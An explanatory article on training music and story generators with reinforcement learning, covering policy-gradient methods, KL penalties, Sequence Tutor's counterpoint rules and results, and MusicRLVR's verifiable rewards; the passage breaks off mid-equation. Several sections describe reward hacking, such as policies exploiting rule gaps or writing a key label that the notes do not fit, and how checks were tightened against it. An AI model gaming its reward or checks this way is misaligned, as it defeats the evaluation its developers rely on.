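# Reinforcement learning for music and story generation with hand-built and classifier-based rewards

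## How a text or music generator is trained against a reward

Reinforcement learning trains a model by letting it act, scoring the result, and adjusting the model to make high-scoring behaviour more probable. Researchers have applied the method to programs that write melodies and stories since at least 2017. Such a program first learns to produce plausible notes or sentences by training on a large collection of existing ones. Reinforcement learning then pushes it towards a property that it did not learn well enough from the collection, such as staying in one key or bringing a plot to a chosen ending. A number called the reward represents that property during training, and much of the method's success or failure depends on how the researchers choose to compute it.

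The idea of combining a statistical model with explicit rules is older than neural networks. *Deep Learning Techniques for Music Generation* (Briot, Hadjeres and Pachet, 2017) traces it back to the *Illiac Suite* of 1957, the first score composed by a computer. Lejaren Hiller and Leonard Isaacson generated its raw material with Markov chains, which pick each event at random with probabilities that depend on the previous event, and then used rules to discard material that lacked the properties they wanted. In the 1980s, Ebcioğlu's program CHORAL wrote four-part chorales in the style of Bach from more than 350 handcrafted rules. With neural networks, the field shifted towards learning a style from a corpus. That works for any genre with enough examples, but a composer has no obvious way to add a rule to a trained network. Training the network against a reward provides a way to do this.

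### Predicting the next token

The generators discussed here write one token at a time. In a story, a token is a word or a piece of a word. In a melody, it can be a single note or a rest. The melody model in *Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2017) had 38 possible actions at each step. A tune can also be written as ordinary text. *Do Language Models Need Music Supervision?* (Liu and Tang, 2026) uses ABC notation, in which letters stand for notes and a few header lines give the key and metre, so the same language model can continue either a story or a tune.

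Some musical terms will recur. An *interval* is the distance in pitch between two notes, counted in semitones. A semitone is the distance between neighbouring piano keys, counting both black and white, and twelve make an octave. A *leap* is a wide interval between consecutive melody notes, as opposed to a step of one or two semitones. A *chord* is several notes sounding together. The *key* of a piece is the set of notes it mostly uses, usually seven of the available twelve, and the *tonic* is the note in that set on which a tune sounds finished (C, in C major). *Metre* is the regular grouping of beats into bars. In 3/4, the notes and rests in every bar add up to three quarter notes. A program can check several of these properties with arithmetic. It checks metre by adding up the durations in each bar, and leaps by comparing the largest interval between adjacent notes with a limit.

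The first stage of training is maximum likelihood. For a sequence of tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$, a model with parameters $\theta$ gives each token a probability that depends on the ones before it, and training adjusts $\theta$ to raise

$$\log p_\theta(x_1,\dots,x_T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

over the whole collection. Each term concerns one token. In principle a perfect fit would capture large-scale form as well, since form shows up in which notes follow which. The recurrent networks of the 2010s, which carried a running summary of the sequence from each token to the next, fell well short of that. Jaques and colleagues described text models whose spelling and punctuation were correct but whose subject shifted so fast that the result was close to nonsense, and melody models that wandered without a theme. Their own melody network predicted the next note in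 held-out songs with 92% accuracy. Yet when it composed on its own, 63.3% of its notes belonged to some excessively repeated segment. A model can evidently be very good at guessing the next note in somebody else's tune and still write dull ones.

Much larger language models have replaced those networks and stay on topic far better, but the general problem remains. Liu and Tang found that current models often break at least one requirement when asked for a tune that must meet several.

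### Generation as a series of decisions

Reinforcement learning has its own terms for this process. The *state* is the prompt plus every token written so far, and the *action* is the next token. The *policy*, written $\pi_\theta$, is the generating model itself, which gives each possible action a probability in each state. Each action only appends a token to the state, so the environment adds no randomness, unlike in robotics or most games.

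The new component is the *reward function*, a procedure that turns an output, or one step of it, into a number. Some properties can be scored at every step. For example, a program can check immediately whether a note is outside the key. Other properties can be scored only once the piece is complete. For these, the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses a sparse reward, which is given for the whole sequence and so doesn't show which tokens were responsible for the score. A 900-word story may score badly because of one sentence, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the difficulty of finding it, known as credit assignment, as an open research problem. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that common practice avoids the problem by treating the entire output as a single action.

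The aim is to maximise the average reward $R(x,y)$ over outputs $y$ that the policy writes for prompts $x$. Ordinary neural-network training would differentiate the reward with respect to $\theta$, but a program that counts repeated notes has no such derivative. REINFORCE, an algorithm due to Ronald Williams, gets round this by differentiating the policy's probabilities instead. Since $\nabla \pi = \pi \, \nabla \log \pi$, the gradient of the average reward becomes an average that sampling can estimate:

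$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) \approx \big(R(x,y) - b(x)\big)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x), \qquad \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

The policy generates an output, the reward function scores it, and the update makes every token of that output somewhat more probable if the score is above the baseline $b$, or less probable if it is below. The reward enters the update only as a multiplier, so it can come from any procedure, and the same algorithm works with both counterpoint rules and literary judgement.

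Subtracting a baseline from the reward removes much of the noise in the gradient estimate. It leaves the expected gradient unchanged because the average of $\nabla \log \pi$ over the policy's own samples is zero. If every melody scores between 90 and 100, training without a baseline pushes up the probability of every sampled melody strongly, and the poor ones almost as much as the good ones. With a baseline of 95, training raises the probability of melodies that score above 95 and lowers the probability of those that score below it. The difference between the reward and the baseline estimates the *advantage*, which is how much better an output is than the policy's average output.

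Algorithms differ largely in how they estimate it. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), long the standard choice for language models, trains a second network of comparable size to predict the reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning, dropped the second network and introduced group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. For each prompt the policy writes a group of $G$ outputs, the reward function gives them scores $r_1,\dots,r_G$, and output $i$ receives the advantage

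$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)},$$

which then applies to all its tokens. Take four melodies with scores of 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1. The mean is 0.5, the standard deviation about 0.28, and the advantages are roughly +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. GRPO also borrows from PPO a clipping rule, which removes the incentive to move any token's probability by more than a set fraction on the strength of one batch. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 outputs per question; Liu and Tang used eight per prompt to train a model on tunes.

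The formula has two consequences that matter for music and fiction. If all the outputs in a group score the same, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group, so an all-or-nothing reward that the policy almost never receives is close to useless. Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the scale of the scores, so 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.49 produce the same advantages as the four scores above. This does little harm with an exact checker, because even small differences are real. But if a judge's scores vary randomly in the second decimal place, the update can reinforce that noise as strongly as it would a real difference.

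In Q-learning, the family of methods used in the 2017 melody experiment, the network instead learns to predict the total future reward from choosing each possible next note. Generation then favours the notes with the highest predictions.

### Staying close to the starting point

An update that responds only to reward will give up anything the reward leaves out, grammar included. The usual safeguard is a *reference model*, a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning began, and a penalty for moving away from it. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained on the modified reward

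$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

If the policy writes a certain story 150 times as often as the reference model, the logarithm is about 5, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the penalty lowers the story's reward by about 0.5. The average of the logarithm over the policy's outputs is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, which gives the *KL penalty* its name. Ziegler and colleagues took the idea from Jaques and colleagues, who had used it to train a melody generator before it became standard in training chatbots.

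The penalty has a neat solution. The policy that maximises the modified reward is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

that is, the reference model with every output reweighted by its reward. For two stories that the reference model finds equally likely and whose rewards differ by one point, $\beta = 1$ makes the better one about 2.7 times as probable as the other. With $\beta = 0.1$ the ratio is about 22,000. So the choice of $\beta$ largely settles whether training tilts the model or all but replaces its range with a few favourites, and it bears directly on *diversity*, how much the outputs differ from one another. The formula also sets a limit: an output to which the reference model gives no probability gets none afterwards, whatever its reward.

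Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty to encourage variety and to keep the policy's output within the range where the reward is still a valid guide. In their style tasks, the penalty was also part of the task definition, because the human raters judged only style and the task relied on it to keep the text coherent and on topic.

Some implementations subtract the KL penalty from the reward at each token, while GRPO includes it as a separate term in the training objective. Lambert reports that KL penalties have become less common as training has shifted towards problems with checkable answers, and that many reasoning-model projects turn them off. The case for dropping the penalty looks weaker in creative work. A checker for a mathematics problem covers most of what people want from the answer, but a reward for stories or tunes typically covers only a few properties and leaves the rest to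 the reference model.

### Where the reward comes from

Rewards for music and stories come from three sources. The first is hand-written code. A *rule-based reward* adds up points and penalties, such as a deduction for each note outside the key. A *verifier* is a program that checks whether a finished output has a stated property, such as a length of sixteen bars. Both take little compute and return the same result every time, and anyone can check a score by reading the code. However, they can only measure properties that their author can express as a computation.

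*Event detectors* apply the approach to fiction. A detector recognises a kind of event in a story, for instance by the class of its verb, so that "wed" and "marry" both count as a marriage. The 2018 experiment on steering plots used a reward of this type. Such a detector can establish that a marriage occurs, but not whether the couple had already met.

The third source of reward is a *learned judge*. A *reward model* is a network trained on human ratings or comparisons to predict how good an output is. An *LLM judge* is a large language model that is instructed to score or compare outputs, without special training. According to *Rewarding Creativity* (2026), learned judges are used because creative writing has no ground-truth answer against which a program could check a story. These sources can overlap. *DeepSeekMath*, for example, trained its reward model on labels from a rule about correct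 answers.

In their survey of earlier research, Ziegler and colleagues list music-theory rewards and event detectors for stories among "algorithmically defined reward functions", along with BLEU and ROUGE, which score translations and summaries by their word overlap with a human-written text. They chose to learn the reward from people because they wanted to work on tasks where programmatic rewards "are poor proxies for our true goals". They ran no experiments on melodies or plots, but on a related task, continuing a passage in a cheerful tone, raters preferred the model trained on human choices to one trained on an automatic sentiment score.

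A *proxy reward* stands in for a quality that nobody can measure directly. Whether a reward is a proxy depends on what the user wants. A correct verifier that checks whether a tune is in 3/4 and ends on the tonic measures success directly if the user asked only for those properties, but it is a proxy if the user wants a good tune, since it measures only properties that good tunes often have. Jaques and colleagues likewise called their own rules "an incomplete measure of task success". Learned judges are also proxies, because a reward model predicts what raters would say. Lambert argues that even a nearly perfect reward model at best correlates with how useful the trained model turns out to be.

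Training against a proxy reward can improve quality for a while and then stop improving it, even as the reward keeps rising. Training past that point is called *over-optimisation*. It differs from overfitting, in which a model memorises its examples and does badly on new ones. An over-optimised model earns more reward on new prompts as well as old, but the higher reward no longer reflects progress towards the goal. *Reward hacking* is a related failure in which the policy raises the score in ways that do not improve the intended quality, or that damage it. For example, if a rule rewards every note in key, a policy can get the maximum score by repeating the tonic for sixteen bars.

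A KL penalty discourages a melody of repeated notes only if the reference model assigns it low probability, and the recurrent networks of the 2010s tended to repeat notes. One variant tested by Jaques and colleagues mixed the original network's probabilities directly into its choices and still produced runs of repeated notes. They thought the likely cause was the original network's tendency to repeat notes.

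## Rewarding melodies for obeying rules of composition

The melody generator with the repeated notes comes from an experiment that used hand-written rules of music as a reward. Jaques and colleagues called the method RL Tuner in 2016 and Sequence Tutor in 2017, when they added a second experiment, on molecules. They started with a network that had learned to continue real tunes, then trained it further by rewarding it for following rules inspired by a counterpoint textbook. The difficulty was getting the network to follow the rules while keeping what it had learned from the tunes.

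Simpler methods can also impose a rule. Briot and Pachet (2017), in *Music Generation by Deep Learning*, describe generating many melodies and keeping those that pass a test, which can take a great deal of computing and may never produce one that passes. A program can also block forbidden notes as the network generates them. This is enough for a rule about the next note but works badly for a rule about a later one. If a tune has to end on C, forcing a C at the last step may attach it to a phrase that was leading to a different note. With reinforcement learning, the network can, at least in principle, learn to prepare for the C several notes ahead.

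### The network and its notes

The generator was a small LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network whose gates control what it stores, outputs and discards. It had one layer of 100 cells and was trained on single-line melodies from 30,000 songs in MIDI, a file format that records which notes to play and when.

The encoding divides a bar into sixteen steps, and at each step the network chooses one of 38 actions. It can start any of 36 pitches across three octaves, end the current note, or do nothing, which prolongs the current note or rest. In a four-beat bar, a quarter note takes four steps, one to start the pitch and three to do nothing. This probably accounts for some of the network's 92% accuracy, since much of what it had to predict was the do-nothing action. The encoding cannot represent loudness or simultaneous notes.

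After this first stage, Jaques and colleagues made three copies of the network. They trained the first with reinforcement learning and moved the second's weights slowly toward the first's to keep training stable. The third stayed frozen as the reference model and supplied, at every step, $p(a \mid s)$, the probability that the original network assigns to action $a$ after the melody so far, $s$.

### The rules

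The rules follow Robert Gauldin's textbook *A Practical Approach to Eighteenth-Century Counterpoint*, with some additions. Jaques and colleagues give the size of the reward for only two of the rules.

- Every note should belong to one chosen key. A note outside it earns a negative reward.
- The melody should begin and end on the tonic, with that note in the first beat and again in the last four beats.
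- The same pitch should not sound more than four times in a row unless a rest or a held note intervenes. Each excessively repeated note costs 100 points.
- The melody should not resemble itself too closely at a delay of one, two or three beats. A penalty applies when the autocorrelation, which compares the melody with a shifted copy of itself and equals 1 for a perfect match, exceeds 0.15.
- The melody should mix small steps with some larger harmonious intervals, and should favour the steps. It should avoid awkward intervals such as augmented sevenths, and jumps of more than an octave.
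- After a leap of a fifth (seven semitones) or more, the melody should leap back or move gradually in the opposite direction. A second leap in the same direction costs points.
- The highest note should occur only once, and so should the lowest. The reward for this is 3 points, which the melody receives at its end.
- The melody should contain motifs, short musical ideas. The program counts any bar with at least three different notes as a motif.
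- The melody should repeat a motif that it has already introduced.

The last rule can coexist with the one on autocorrelation, though they seem to contradict each other. The autocorrelation penalty applies only to repeats up to three beats apart, and in four-beat bars, a motif that returns in the next bar does so after four beats.

A rule can differ between a paper and its code, and training responds only to the code. Mira et al. (2023), in *Automated composition of Galician Xota*, extended the system to a folk dance and described how the original program worked. It allowed up to four repeats in a row, six if rests or held notes came between them, and eight if both did. It rewarded the tonic only as the first and last event, so a tune that opened with a rest and then played the tonic earned nothing. Mira et al. called this "somewhat inadequate". The original lead author gave a third version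 in a blog post for Magenta, Google's project on machine learning in the arts. In that post, *Tuning recurrent networks with reinforcement learning* (2016), the first note of the final bar should be the tonic.

Jaques and colleagues did not claim that these characteristics were "exhaustive, strictly necessary for good composition, or even particularly interesting". The blog post calls the set a first attempt that someone with musical training could easily improve. Good tunes can break the rules. No bar of "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star" has more than two different pitches, so the song contains no motif by the program's definition. Its highest note also sounds twice in a row each time the opening phrase occurs, so the song doesn't earn the reward for a unique peak.

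### Combining the rules with the learned probabilities

To keep the network close to what it had learned from real tunes, the method adds the reference model's log-probability for each note to the reward:

$$r(s,a) = \log p(a \mid s) + \frac{r_{\mathrm{MT}}(s,a)}{c}.$$

Here $r_{\mathrm{MT}}$ is the total score from the music-theory rules, and $c$ is a constant that divides it, so a smaller $c$ gives the rules more influence. The main results use $c = 0.5$, which doubles every rule score.

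The logarithm penalizes unlikely notes. A note with a reference probability of 0.5 gets a penalty of about 0.7, and one with a probability of 0.01 gets a penalty of about 4.6. With $c = 0.5$, the second note has to earn about 2 more points from the rules than the first to make up the difference.

This reward is closely related to the KL penalty. In the KL-control version of the problem, training maximises

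$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \frac{r_{\mathrm{MT}}(s_t,a_t)}{c} - \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t)\,\|\,p(\cdot \mid s_t)\big)\Big].$$

Multiplying the whole expression by $c$ gives the rule score minus $c$ times the divergence, so $c$ has the same role as $\beta$ in the penalty used for language models. The divergence at one step is the policy's average of $\log \pi - \log p$. Subtracting it adds $\log p$, as in the first formula, but also adds the average of $-\log \pi$, which is the policy's *entropy*. Entropy is zero when the policy always picks the same note and largest when it picks all notes equally often. The KL version therefore rewards the policy for spreading probability across notes, unlike the first formula.

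The effect is easiest to see for a single note. Leaving out $s$, the quantity to maximise is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_a \pi(a)\Big[\frac{r_{\mathrm{MT}}(a)}{c} + \log p(a) - \log \pi(a)\Big].$$

Define a candidate policy by multiplying each reference probability by $e^{r_{\mathrm{MT}}(a)/c}$ and rescaling so that the results sum to one:

$$\pi^*(a) = \frac{p(a)\,e^{r_{\mathrm{MT}}(a)/c}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{a} p(a)\,e^{r_{\mathrm{MT}}(a)/c}.$$

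Taking logarithms gives $r_{\mathrm{MT}}(a)/c + \log p(a) = \log \pi^*(a) + \log Z$. Put this into the bracket and the objective becomes

$$J(\pi) = \log Z - \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The first term does not depend on the policy. The second is a divergence, which is zero when the policy equals $\pi^*$ and positive otherwise, so the best policy is $\pi^*$. The same steps, applied to whole stories or tunes instead of single notes, prove the general formula for the best policy under a KL penalty.

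Suppose the reference model gives three possible notes probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the rules score them −1, +1 and 0. The formula then gives these policies:

| | First note | Second note | Third note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference probability | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Rule score | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Policy at $c = 2$ | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.10 |
| Policy at $c = 0.5$ | 0.03 | 0.92 | 0.04 |

With a two-point difference in rule score, the original favourite remains a common choice at $c = 2$ but almost disappears at $c = 0.5$.

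Without the entropy term, the best policy always plays the note with the highest value of $\log p + r_{\mathrm{MT}}/c$. In this example, that is the second note at both settings, but it becomes the first note if $c$ rises past about 2.9. A small change in $c$ can therefore replace one note entirely with another, whereas the probabilities shift gradually under the KL version.

The penalty of 100 for a repeated note is far larger than the others. At $c = 0.5$ it multiplies the note's probability by $e^{-200}$, or roughly $10^{-87}$. Even if the reference model gave the repeated note a probability of almost 1 and an alternative only one in a million, the optimal policy would choose the alternative. At $c = 2$ the factor is still only about $10^{-22}$. The penalty is in effect a ban, so only the milder rules are balanced against the data.

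Multiplication also makes it hard to promote notes that the original network almost never played. At $c = 0.5$, one point of reward makes a note about 7.4 times as probable relative to a note with no reward, which makes little difference if the note started at one in a million. Mira et al. ran into this problem with only 712 melodies in their chosen style. They wanted a starting network with broad probabilities so that it could adapt to new rules, so they transposed each training melody to 24 other pitches.

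### Three ways to learn the policy

A note may be good because of what it makes possible next. All three variants of the method are forms of Q-learning, so their estimates account for later rewards. They differ in the target that training moves the estimate towards, and in how they use the estimates to choose notes. In the table, $s'$ is the melody after the new action, $a'$ is a possible next action, and $\gamma$ is a discount on later rewards.

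| Variant | Target for the estimate | Choice of note |
|---|---|---|
| Q | $\log p(a \mid s) + r_{\mathrm{MT}}/c + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$ | the action with the highest $Q$ |
| Ψ | $\log p(a \mid s) + r_{\mathrm{MT}}/c + \gamma \log \sum_{a'} e^{\Psi(s',a')}$ | probability proportional to $e^{\Psi(s,a)}$ |
| G | $r_{\mathrm{MT}}/c + \gamma \log \sum_{a'} p(a' \mid s')\,e^{G(s',a')}$ | probability proportional to $p(a \mid s)\,e^{G(s,a)}$ |

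Q-learning values a position in the melody by its single best continuation. The Ψ variant uses a soft maximum, the logarithm of a sum of exponentials over all continuations. Two continuations worth 2 and 0 give about 2.1, close to the better one, while two worth 2 each give about 2.7. The extra value comes from having a second good option, which is how the entropy term of the KL version enters the calculation.

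The G variant solves the same problem as Ψ but keeps the reference model outside the network. Substituting $\Psi = \log p + G$ into the second row of the table gives the third. With perfect learning, both would reach the same policy, so any difference in their melodies must come from training. The starting point may explain some of it. All the networks started with the weights of the original network, which already outputs $\log p$ up to a constant. This is a natural first guess for Ψ, but the G variant multiplies by $p$ again, so its first policy is proportional to $p^2$ and exaggerates the original network's habits, including its repeated notes.

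Training ran for a million iterations. The program stored the steps of the melodies it had played and learned from random batches of them, because consecutive notes are too similar to make good batches. In the reported runs, it mostly played the action with the highest estimate and occasionally a random one, to keep trying alternatives.

The discount $\gamma$ was 0.5, so a reward loses half its value with each step of delay, and a step is a sixteenth of a bar. The penalty of 100 counts for 6.25 points one beat before it is applied, while the 3-point reward for a unique peak counts for less than a ten-thousandth of a point one bar before the end. The method can in principle prepare for distant events, but this discount limited its planning to little more than a beat or two ahead.

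### How the melodies changed

Jaques and colleagues generated 100,000 melodies from each model and measured how well they followed the rules.

| Measure | Original network | Q | Ψ | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes excessively repeated | 63.3% | 0.0% | 0.02% | 0.03% |
| Notes outside the key | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.6% | 28.7% |
| Autocorrelation, one beat | −0.16 | −0.11 | −0.10 | 0.55 |
| Autocorrelation, two beats | 0.14 | 0.03 | −0.01 | 0.31 |
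| Autocorrelation, three beats | −0.13 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.17 |
| Melodies starting on the tonic | 0.9% | 28.8% | 28.7% | 0.0% |
| Leaps followed by a resolution | 77.2% | 91.1% | 90.0% | 52.2% |
| Melodies with a unique highest note | 64.7% | 56.4% | 59.4% | 37.1% |
| Melodies with a unique lowest note | 49.4% | 51.9% | 58.3% | 56.5% |
| Notes in a motif | 5.9% | 75.7% | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Notes in a repeated motif | 0.007% | 0.11% | 0.09% | 0.01% |

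The ban on repetition worked almost perfectly in all three variants. Q and Ψ also resolved more of their leaps. They began on the tonic far more often, but still in fewer than a third of their melodies.

Other measures improved little or got worse. The original network almost never left the key, and reinforcement learning made all three variants do so more often. For Q and Ψ the share remained tiny, but the paper's statement that these models learned to play in key gives the training credit for something the network could already do. The average autocorrelation had also been below the 0.15 limit from the start at all three delays. The G variant exceeded the limit at every one of them. (The paper prints its value at three beats as 17; Magenta gives the correct 0.17.)

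Fewer melodies had a unique highest note after training than before. Jaques and colleagues thought the most likely reason was the small reward, only 3 points compared with a penalty of 100, and they suggested that adjusting the rewards could improve the results. The discount could also explain the result, because a melody often peaks long before it ends, and at that point the discounted value of a reward given at the end is almost nothing. Even 100 points would be worth only 0.0015 points one bar earlier. A larger reward might have changed the last few notes, but hardly the shape of the tune. Mira et al. note more generally that a programmer can reward any pattern, with no guarantee that the reward will affect the music.

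The rise in motifs from 5.9% to 75.7% is the largest gain in the table, but it shows only that the melodies became more varied. A program that picked four pitches at random from the 36 available for each bar would score almost perfectly on this rule, because more than 99% of such sets contain at least three different pitches. The ban on repetition also pushes the network towards bars with several different notes, so the two largest improvements overlap.

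Reinforcement learning fixed local faults, but the trained melodies almost never repeated a musical idea, and repetition is mainly how listeners recognise one. The share of notes in a repeated motif rose about sixteenfold under Q, but only to about one note in 900. Jaques and colleagues had introduced the method with the complaint that networks of this kind wander without a theme, yet the rule most directly concerned with themes had almost no effect. Mira et al. similarly judged that the original rules gave the music no recognisable style or long-term structure.

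Only the G variant still produced runs of repeated notes, yet the program counted just 0.03% of its notes as excessively repeated. The rule allows runs of four, and longer runs if they include rests or held notes, so a policy can stay within the limit and still repeat notes in the way the limit was meant to discourage.

### What listeners preferred

Jaques and colleagues also tested which melodies people preferred, since a tune can follow the rules more closely without being better. Participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, heard two randomly selected melodies and rated which they preferred. The study collected 192 ratings, and each of the four models was included in 92 comparisons. Listeners rated the melodies of all three trained variants significantly higher than those of the original network ($p < 0.001$). They also preferred Q and Ψ to G,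 but the study found no significant difference between Q and Ψ.

That is good evidence that training against rules plus learned probabilities produced more pleasant melodies than the original network did, but much weaker evidence about which part of the reward was responsible. The original network was a weak baseline, because nearly two thirds of its notes were part of an excessive repetition. Listeners may have been responding mostly to the removal of these repetitions, in which case a filter that blocked the fifth repeat might have done nearly as well. The four models that people heard included neither such a filter nor a version with one rule removed.

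The study also leaves open how much the learned probabilities contributed. Jaques and colleagues trained a model on the rules alone but did not include it in the listening study. They compared it with the others only on the rule score and the average $\log p$ that the reference model assigned to each model's notes. The rules-only model's average was −3.65, equivalent to a probability of about 0.026 per action. Since there are 38 actions and 1/38 is also about 0.026, they described its policy as essentially random relative to the reference model. The three variants had higher averages.

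The comparison with randomness is only rough. Choosing uniformly among the 38 actions would give an average of $\log(1/38)$, about −3.64, only if the reference model gave every action the same probability. When the model gives one action most of the probability, random choices score much lower on average, because most of them are very unlikely under the model. Its predictions on real tunes were confident. If they were nearly as confident on the rules-only melodies, those melodies were still more like real tunes than random notes would have been. Also, $\log p$ measures how far training moved the policy from the original network, and a melody can be improbable under a dull network without sounding bad.

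The rest of the evidence for the learned probabilities is mixed. Of the three variants, G stayed closest to the original network by this measure, and people liked it least. Jaques and colleagues could raise the average $\log p$ of every variant by increasing $c$, but chose 0.5 because the melodies sounded better to them. Too much weight on the data term may make melodies worse, but removing it could make them worse still. Testing this would require playing listeners rules-only melodies alongside those of Q or Ψ.

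A related test on jazz suggests what might go wrong without such a safeguard. *BebopNet Supplementary Material* describes using beam search on a network that writes improvised solos, to find solos that maximise a hand-written score for staying within the harmony. Beam search extends several promising versions of a solo at once and keeps the highest-scoring ones, without changing the network. The search raised the harmony score, but the document warns that maximising a predefined musical reward may lead to undesired results, and it compares the approach to reward hacking.

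Human taste had already shaped Sequence Tutor's reward before the listening study. Jaques and colleagues chose $c$ and the individual reward values because these produced the melodies they found most pleasant. The kinds of rule came from the textbook, but the numbers, such as a 100-point penalty for a repeated note and 3 points for a unique peak, came from the researchers' own listening. Another team using the same textbook could have trained a model that wrote noticeably different melodies.

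## Rewarding scores that pass a program's checks

*Bach2Bach* (Kotecha, 2018) applied most of Sequence Tutor's rules to a network that could write several notes at once. One LSTM ran along time and another ran up through the notes at each moment, so each note could depend on the lower notes already chosen. Kotecha trained this network on one or two dozen of Bach's fugues, then trained it further on the same kind of reward, again with $c = 0.5$. The second stage lasted 50,000 iterations, a twentieth as many as in Sequence Tutor. It also used Sequence Tutor's 38-action encoding, which allows only one note at a time, so the results are weak evidence about rules for harmony.

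Kotecha generated 1,000 songs from each model. After reinforcement learning, the share of excessively repeated notes fell from 47.7% to 17.0%, and the share of notes in a motif rose from 3.2% to 49.3%. The paper's table shows worse results for playing in key and for unique highest and lowest notes, although the text lists all three as improvements. Notes outside the key rose from 0.4% to 2.7%, and melodies with a unique highest note fell from 42.9% to 34.7%.

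The only outside listener was Joseph Dubiel, a professor of music at Columbia University. He thought the sample lost its way every few beats, with pauses at arbitrary moments, and he suspected that the models focused too narrowly on pitch. Nearly all the rules in the reward did concern pitch. But he commented on only one sample and had no earlier version to compare it with, so his remarks don't show whether the rules helped.

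### Eight properties and a gate

Both experiments rewarded every melody for the same list of properties. Liu and Tang's MusicRLVR instead applies rules that depend on the request. One prompt might ask for a tune in D minor with no leap wider than an octave, and another for sixteen bars of 6/8 that end on G. RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which developers also use for mathematics problems, where a program can check the answer. Liu and Tang trained Qwen3-4B, a general language model with four billion parameters, to write tunes in ABC notation.

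In ABC, capital letters are the notes of the octave that starts at middle C, lower-case letters are the octave above, a number after a note multiplies its length, and a vertical line ends a bar. If the header sets the basic length to an eighth note, `B2 B2 AG` means two quarter notes and two eighth notes, which fill a 3/4 bar.

The program can check eight kinds of property:

| Property | What the program checks | Values in the training requests |
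|---|---|---|
| Key | The header and the notes both fit the requested key | 13 keys |
| Metre | The header matches, and every bar has the right total duration | 2/4, 3/4, 4/4, 6/8 |
| Length | The number of bars matches, with no incomplete first or last bar | 8, 12 or 16 bars |
| Range | Every note lies between two given pitches | Four ranges |
| Final note | The last note has the requested name, in any octave | Any note name, or one of three notes of the key if the request names a key |
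| Rhythm | Every note has an allowed duration, and there are no rests | Four sets of durations |
| Leap | No interval between neighbouring notes exceeds the limit | 7, 9 or 12 semitones |
| Form | Four-bar units repeat and differ in the requested pattern | AABA, AABB, ABAB |

A request can combine at most seven requirements, because the form requirement fixes the length at sixteen bars and so cannot be combined with the length requirement. Liu and Tang tested the program on 32 scores they had built to have known properties, and all 32 verdicts were correct. They also took a tune that met six requirements and broke them one at a time. Each time, only the verdict for the broken requirement changed.

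A tune first has to pass a validation gate. The gate rejects an output if the program can't find or read any ABC notation in it, if it contains repeat signs or chords, or if it has fewer than eight notes or four bars. Rejected outputs get a reward of zero, however many of the requested properties they have. Without the gate, a model asked for a certain key and range could earn partial credit with a fragment of two or three notes, which can easily satisfy both.

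The original gate had gaps. For example, it could let through a second voice, because most checks covered only the first. Liu and Tang later wrote a stricter version and rechecked the saved outputs. Every tune that their three main trained models had got right also passed the stricter gate, so those models had not gained from the gaps.

### Checking the key

Seven of the checks require only counting or comparing, but checking the key is harder. A program that read only the ABC header would accept a tune in C major labelled as G major. A policy in training could learn to write the expected key label regardless of the notes.

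The alternative is to estimate the key from the notes. Standard methods measure how much a tune uses each of the twelve pitches and choose the key whose typical pattern fits best. When Liu and Tang tried this on 400 traditional Irish tunes, the estimate matched the key in the header for only 75% of them. Many of the mismatches were between relative keys, such as C major and A minor, which share seven notes but have different tonics. Accepting either key of such a pair raised agreement to 89%.

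The final rule requires the header to match the request exactly and the estimated key to be either the requested one or its relative. The check is deterministic, but it depends on that estimate. The rule blocks the simplest way of gaming the check but makes it somewhat less accurate. A tune that sounds in A minor passes as C major if it is labelled C major. If the headers on the Irish tunes are correct, the program also rejects about one correctly labelled tune in nine.

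### From verdicts to a reward

The simplest reward would be 1 for a tune that meets every requirement and 0 for any other. MusicRLVR instead gives partial credit, with a bonus for meeting everything. For a request with $k$ requirements, a tune that passes the gate earns

$$R = 0.7\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} s_i + 0.3\,A,$$

where $s_i$ is the credit for requirement $i$, and $A$ is 1 if the tune meets all of them and 0 otherwise. For every property except form, $s_i$ is either 0 or 1.

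Form gets finer credit. An AABA tune has four units of four bars, of which the first, second and fourth must be identical and the third different. The program compares the second and fourth units with the first, bar by bar, and calculates the fraction of bars that match, $\bar e$. It also checks whether the third unit differs from the first at all, which gives a contrast score $v$ of 1 or 0. The credit for form is

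$$s_{\text{form}} = 0.7\,\bar e + 0.3\,v.$$

Suppose a request has three requirements: a key, a range and an AABA form. A tune meets the first two, has four of the eight compared bars matching, and has a third unit that differs from the first. Its form credit is $0.7 \times 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.65$, and its reward is

$$R = 0.7 \times \frac{1 + 1 + 0.65}{3} + 0.3 \times 0 \approx 0.62.$$

A second tune with the same form but the wrong key would earn about 0.39. An all-or-nothing reward would give both tunes 0.

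The difference matters because GRPO gets no signal from a group whose outputs all score the same. In a group of eight tunes, each with a probability $p$ of meeting every requirement, an all-or-nothing reward produces such a tie with probability

$$(1-p)^8 + p^8.$$

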